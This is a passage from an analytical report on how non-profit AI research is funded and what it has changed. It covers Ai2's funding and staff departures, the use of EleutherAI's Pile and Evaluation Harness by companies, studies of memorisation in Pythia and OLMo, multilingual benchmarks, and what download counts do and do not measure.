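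| One model like Arcee's Trinity | $20 million | $500 million |
| Ai2's NSF and Nvidia award | $30 million | $760 million |
| OpenAI's planned compute for 2026 | $50 billion | $1.25 trillion |

A single rich donor could endow a group that studies small models and make it permanently independent. But an endowment can't keep a laboratory near the frontier. If the leading companies triple their compute each year and the laboratory's stays the same, after three years its compute relative to theirs will be 1/27 of what it was at the start.

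Who holds the endowment also matters. The Fund for Science and Technology has $3.1 billion, and spending 4 per cent of it a year would provide $124 million. But the fund also supports bioscience and the environment, and it decides how to divide the money. Ai2 would have been better protected by its own endowment of a quarter of the fund's size than by being the main AI beneficiary of a foundation whose priorities could change.

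Ai2 provides the clearest evidence on multi-year public funding, and the results are mixed. The five-year award survived the departures, and the cluster opened two months after Farhadi left, but the award could not keep the OLMo team. NSF made it under a programme for research infrastructure, and a cluster is easier to guarantee for five years than a team of researchers with offers from Microsoft. A similar award with long contracts for researchers might have kept more of them, though probably not Farhadi, who wanted to work at a larger scale than the award allowed.

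The public share of the award, $75 million from NSF, is small by government standards. It comes to $15 million a year, less than 0.2 per cent of NSF's 2024 budget of $9.06 billion. Researchers value long awards because most proposals fail. According to the same announcement, NSF receives more than 40,000 proposals a year and funds about 11,000, so nearly three in four are turned down. A team that has to apply every year spends much of its time writing proposals and can't promise anyone a job. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* argues that ambitious safety research needs sustained support, since companies have weaker reasons to pay for basic work that comes before a product.

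Governments can also withdraw funding, so a programme may benefit from having several sponsors. If each sponsor has a 20 per cent chance of leaving in any year, a programme with one sponsor has the same chance of losing all its funding. With four equal and independent sponsors, the chance of losing all of them is 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent, but the chance of losing at least one is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 per cent. The programme is therefore much less likely to collapse, but its staff will probably have to spend part of the year looking for money more often.

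Funding from a government, a foundation and a company is safer than funding from four AI companies, which could all cut their grants at once if AI investment fell. EleutherAI's survival since 2023 is some evidence that having several backers helps, though it now has fewer staff than when it became an institute.

Joint appointments let a researcher hold a university post and a job elsewhere. Farhadi, Hajishirzi and Krishna kept their positions at the University of Washington when they joined Microsoft. Students may keep their supervisors and learn from people who have worked on very large models. But a professor who also works on secret models can't discuss all of that work in a seminar, and may steer students away from topics that overlap with it.

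If Hajishirzi remains the University of Washington's co-principal investigator, a Microsoft employee will help direct a public project to build fully open models. Noah Smith also holds a university chair, but his other employer is Ai2, which wants to publish its results. A university that lets researchers also work for a company could require them to disclose their outside work, let students publish without the company's approval, and have someone else decide on grants that affect the company.

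## What open and grant-funded research has changed

Ai2 has lost the core of the team that built OLMo, but anyone can still use the models, data and software that the team published. Work of this kind has changed how companies test their models and what researchers know about training. There is much less evidence that it has limited what the leading companies can do.

### Training text that companies borrowed

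EleutherAI released the Pile at the end of 2020. According to EleutherAI's *The Common Pile v0.1*, it was by far the largest pre-training data set that its own creators had made public. Researchers testing a new model design could use it to train on the same text as everyone else, so a difference in results came from the design.

Large companies also used the Pile. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) describes a model from Microsoft and Nvidia with 530 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3. Eleven of its 15 training data sets came from the Pile and supplied about 61 per cent of the text it trained on. The developers also followed EleutherAI's approach to cleaning web pages when they prepared more text. EleutherAI created the Pile, but its own largest model had only 20 billion parameters.

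Apple also trained small language models on public text, in *OpenELM* (Mehta, Sekhavat and colleagues, 2024). About an eighth of the text came from the Pile and a third from Dolma, Ai2's collection. Apple's 1.1-billion-parameter model beat Ai2's slightly larger OLMo by an average of 2.36 points across five tests, after training on half as many tokens. Ai2's data had helped a much richer organisation overtake it, but Apple also published its training code, logs and checkpoints, which gave researchers another model to study.

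At least one of today's leading laboratories also used the Pile. Proof News reported that Anthropic, Apple and Nvidia had trained models on the Pile's transcripts of more than 173,000 YouTube videos without paying their creators (BigDATAwire, *Are Tech Giants ‘Piling’ On Small Content Creators to Train Their AI?*, 2024).

### A common way to test models

EleutherAI's Evaluation Harness has probably stayed influential for longer than the Pile. A developer chooses a test, and the software puts the questions to a model, collects the answers and calculates a score. A short file for each test specifies the questions, the wording around them and the rule for extracting an answer.

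Small choices in this process can change the result, so two laboratories could honestly report different scores for the same model. Suppose a multiple-choice question has two answers, and a model gives the one-word answer "rain" a probability of 10 per cent and the four-word answer "a long dry summer" 2 per cent. If the tester compares total probabilities, the model's answer is "rain". But longer answers almost always have lower totals, so many testers adjust for length. The average probability per word of the longer answer is 0.02^(1/4), or about 38 per cent, so under this rule the model's answer is "a long dry summer".

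The Harness makes such choices visible and easy to copy, but developers can still make different ones. Microsoft and Nvidia started from the Harness but changed the scoring rule for a reading test, partly because their model did better under the new rule. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which describes models developed in Spain, reports that scores also changed with the version of the supporting software and the way a model was divided among chips.

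According to *lm eval*, the download page for EleutherAI's Evaluation Harness, the software has been used by Nvidia, Cohere and dozens of other organisations, and in hundreds of papers. Hugging Face ran its popular leaderboard of open models on the Harness, which helped make it a common choice. It is still used near the frontier. In June 2026, Nvidia used its own version of the Harness to compare the base model of the 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra with base models from DeepSeek, Mistral, Moonshot and Z.ai. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) points readers to the settings so that they can repeat the tests.

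This is the best-documented effect of any non-profit project in AI. A company can still choose which tests to publish, but outsiders can rerun those tests on any model whose weights they can download.

### How models memorise text

Pythia and OLMo have also helped researchers find out when a model memorises its training text, which matters for privacy and copyright.

It is hard to measure how much a model has memorised a passage because the model might have predicted it well anyway. A proverb is easy to continue even for a model that has never met that exact sentence. Ideally, a researcher would train the same model twice, with and without the passage, but this costs too much for a large model. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, borrowed a cheaper method from economics called difference-in-differences. They compared passages that a model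 trained on with passages that EleutherAI had held back from training:

memorisation = (improvement on trained passages) − (improvement on held-back passages).

If a model's score improves by 20 points on some passages around the time it trains on them, and by 12 points on held-back passages over the same period, memorisation accounts for the 8-point difference, assuming the model would otherwise have improved equally on both.

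The team applied the method to Pythia models of eight sizes, using a checkpoint from every 1,000 training steps. They used Pythia's published data order to identify the passages each model was trained on between one checkpoint and the next. They sampled 100 passages from each interval, about 14,300 in all, and compared them with 2,000 held-out passages.

Larger models memorised more text and retained it for longer, while the smallest, with 70 million parameters, showed no measurable memorisation. The models at first strongly memorised text they were trained on early, but later lost much of it. After one pass through the data, they retained the most recent passages best. The pattern in a model with 410 million parameters also predicted that in the 12-billion-parameter model. A developer who has to train on sensitive text could therefore use it early in training, and test that plan on a small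 model first.

This contradicts the Pythia team's conclusion that a passage's place in the training order makes little difference. Biderman and colleagues counted passages that a model could continue word for word. Lesci and colleagues measured changes in the probability of a whole passage, which can rise a good deal without the model reproducing it. Lesci and colleagues suspect that the different measures and statistics explain the disagreement. They studied only English models from one family, so the question isn't settled. But a second group was able to challenge the first using the same models, data and checkpoints, as supporters of full openness had promised.

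Researchers still rely on Pythia. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) finds that most of the mechanisms for memorising text form in roughly the first 10,000 of Pythia's 143,000 training steps, and that later training mainly maintains them. *Position* (2026), which calls for more research on how models change during training, says that predicting which passages a large model will memorise is still an unsolved problem.

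OLMo's data has made it possible to ask how often a model copies text when nobody is trying to make it do so. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, collected 200,000 outputs from OLMo 3 and two smaller fully open models, and searched for each one in the complete training text. For OLMo 3 alone, the searchable index took up 52 terabytes. They counted outputs that included at least 50 consecutive tokens from the training data:

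| What the model received | Outputs with a long copied passage |
|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4 to 0.9 per cent |
| A new sentence similar to the training text | 1.4 to 2.8 per cent |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0 to 13.6 per cent |
| Nothing | 1.9 to 41.4 per cent |

The highest figure came from OLMo 3. Most of what it copied without a prompt was code and programming exercises, which often appear many times in training data. Researchers usually test for copying by giving a model the start of a document, and for OLMo 3 that test would have missed most of the copying. The results apply to base models, and post-training could raise or lower the figures.

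*Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) tests a way to stop models reproducing memorised text. Because OLMo's training data is public, the researchers could confirm that the model had trained on each passage. Meta has not released Llama 2's training data, so they had to search a public text collection instead and could not tell whether Llama 2 had trained on the passages it reproduced.

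### Languages that companies neglect

AI Singapore's work with Meta and Google on SEA-LION brought South-East Asian languages to the attention of two large companies. This plausibly improved the companies' own models in those languages, but the models might have improved anyway, since companies want customers in Indonesia and Vietnam.

There is better evidence that public projects have made it easier to measure how well models handle a language. Salamandra's developers tested it with IberoBench, a set of tests in the languages of Spain and Portugal. People either translated the questions or wrote them in the language being tested, and any developer can run them through the Harness. *CLARIN-PT-LDB* (2026) describes a public leaderboard for Portuguese, also built on the Harness, where anyone can submit an open model. As Masakhane found with Dendi, a poor test can hide the fact that a model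 is useless, so good tests in a language are valuable even to people who never use the model that came with them.

The models themselves have had less success. Tan and colleagues named SEA-LION and Salamandra as public models that hardly anyone uses. Companies have also become strong competitors in many languages, and Google's Gemma 4 easily beat the larger Apertus 1.5 on multilingual knowledge.

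Non-commercial work matters most where companies have no reason to compete. Mozilla gives the example of te reo Māori, which has almost no commercial market. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for the language under a licence that leaves the recordings with the communities that provided them. Probably no one else would have built the models on those terms. Their effect on speakers could be measured by how many people use them, or by how many hours of old recordings they make searchable.

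### Where contributors went

Open projects have trained people who went on to start organisations of their own. EleutherAI's members wrote 28 papers and released 10 pieces of software in the 18 months before it became an institute in 2023. Connor Leahy and Sid Black left to run Conjecture, Louis Castricato founded CarperAI to work on learning from human preferences, and Tanishq Abraham founded MedARC to apply large models to medicine. In a retrospective EleutherAI published at the time, Leahy said the group had given him the skills and friendships he needed for his next step.

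Companies that hire people from open projects, as Microsoft did with the model builders from Ai2, benefit from training they didn't pay for. Shared software also makes skills easier to transfer. BigScience and Cohere both used the Harness, so someone who had learned to test models in a volunteer project could do the same job at a company with little retraining.

These careers are weak evidence that open communities produce researchers who would not otherwise have become researchers, because people who build a language model in their spare time are already unusually able and determined. EleutherAI's summer mentoring programme could provide a fairer test. If it had more suitable applicants than places, it could choose among them by lottery and, five years later, compare the careers of those it accepted with those it turned away.

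### What download counts measure

People download company models far more than non-profit ones. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 leading open language models, mainly through Hugging Face. Alibaba's Qwen models had 942.1 million downloads by March 2026, about 617 million of them after the start of September 2025. Models from the non-profit Ai2 had 14.8 million between August 2025 and late March 2026, so Qwen gained at least 40 times as many in a slightly shorter period. Lambert worked at Ai2 when the report came out, so he had no obvious reason to make its models look unpopular.

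Ai2 still had more downloads than IBM, which had 8.6 million over the same months, and about half as many as Nvidia. By May 2026, Pythia's 160-million-parameter version had 13.4 million downloads, which put it eighth among models with fewer than a billion parameters. That is unusual for a model from 2023, since most Hugging Face users move quickly to newer ones.

The distribution across the whole site is even more lopsided. One study cited by Linåker and colleagues found that 1 per cent of models drew 99 per cent of downloads. The average model in that group therefore had almost 10,000 times as many downloads as the average model outside it. The concentration is less extreme than it sounds, because the top 1 per cent of the site's nearly two million models is still about 20,000 models, and many of the rest are experiments that their creators never expected anyone else to use.

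Download counts are also a poor measure of use. Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files, so an automated test that fetches a small model 50 times a day adds 18,250 downloads in a year, while a bank that downloads a large model once and uses it to serve a million customers adds one. Automated tests tend to use small models, which may explain part of Pythia's total. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of all downloads.

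Lambert and Brand correct for size by dividing a model's downloads by those of the tenth-ranked model in its size class at the same age. A model with 300,000 downloads after 30 days scores 3 if the tenth-ranked model had 100,000 at that age. OpenAI's larger open model still scored 20 after six months. The score shows which new models are popular for their size, but it can't distinguish downloads by researchers from downloads by automated tests.

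Companies also lead on other measures. In February 2026, 69 per cent of new adaptations on Hugging Face started from Qwen. Even researchers depend on company models. In his Harvard lecture, Lambert listed the open models that have mattered most for research, and half were open-weight models from Meta and Alibaba.

However, model download counts leave out much of what non-profits have contributed. Microsoft and Nvidia trained on the Pile, and Nvidia tested Nemotron with the Harness, neither of which required downloading an EleutherAI model. The counts are good evidence that non-profits have not taken many users from companies, but they are a poor measure of non-profits' influence on research.

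### Prices, disclosure and regulators

Non-profits have had little visible effect on the leading companies' prices. Mozilla calculates that the price of the cheapest model of roughly GPT-4's ability fell about 60-fold in 45 months, but the open models that put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic came from companies such as DeepSeek. Few customers would have replaced GPT with Pythia or OLMo. Free data and software may have lowered prices indirectly by making it cheaper for new companies to start. But Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple, the best-documented corporate users of the Pile, could all have afforded to collect their own text.

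EleutherAI observes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind used to publish a good deal about their training data but have published much less since 2023. It blames dozens of copyright lawsuits, and researchers at some companies told it that lawsuits had prevented them from releasing their work on data.

The Pile helped people hold the companies that used it accountable, but it may also have accidentally given other companies a reason to disclose less. Writers and video makers who found their work in the dataset could complain about the companies that had used it, while a company that kept its data secret was harder to accuse. Lawsuits can't fully explain the secrecy, since several leading developers also stopped publishing their models' parameter counts, which have nothing to do with copyright. They probably also wanted to keep useful information from competitors.

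EleutherAI spent two years working with universities, companies and other non-profits to assemble the Common Pile, eight terabytes of openly licensed and public-domain text. It trained two 7-billion-parameter models on this text, and they performed about as well as models trained on similar amounts of unlicensed text. This weakens the claim that a good model needs text its developer has no permission to use. The claim may still hold for the largest models, because there may not be enough openly licensed text to train them. Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on 36 trillion tokens, 18 times as many as EleutherAI used.

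Regulators can now check some claims for themselves. The Harness works through commercial APIs as well as on downloaded models, so an official with paid access could put the same questions to several companies' models. The UK's AI Security Institute has also worked directly with the non-profit EleutherAI, joining its study of filtered training data. But regulators still rely on companies for the most important facts. Barmina and colleagues can measure how much OLMo 3 copies from its training data because Ai2 published that data. If OpenAI told a court that GPT rarely copies its training text, nobody outside the company could run the same check.

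It would take a comparison to show that non-profit work caused any of these changes:

| Possible effect | A comparison that would test it |
|---|---|
| Lower prices | Whether new companies that started from non-profit data or software entered the market sooner, and charged less, than similar companies that did not |
| More disclosure | Whether a company publishes more about its training after working with a non-profit than similar companies do over the same period |
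| Regulators who rely less on companies | How often officials reject a company's claim when outsiders can check it, and when they cannot |

Prices and disclosure are difficult to study this way because there are few leading companies and they all watch one another. Languages would be easier to study. A researcher could choose pairs of languages with similar numbers of speakers and similar amounts of text online, in which a project such as Masakhane had published a data set for only one language. The method that measured memorisation in Pythia would then apply. If the leading companies' models improved by 15 points in the languages with new data and by 10 in the others, the data sets would probably account for the 5-point difference. The true effect could be larger, because a model that learns one language often gets better at related ones, which would also raise scores in the languages without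 new data.
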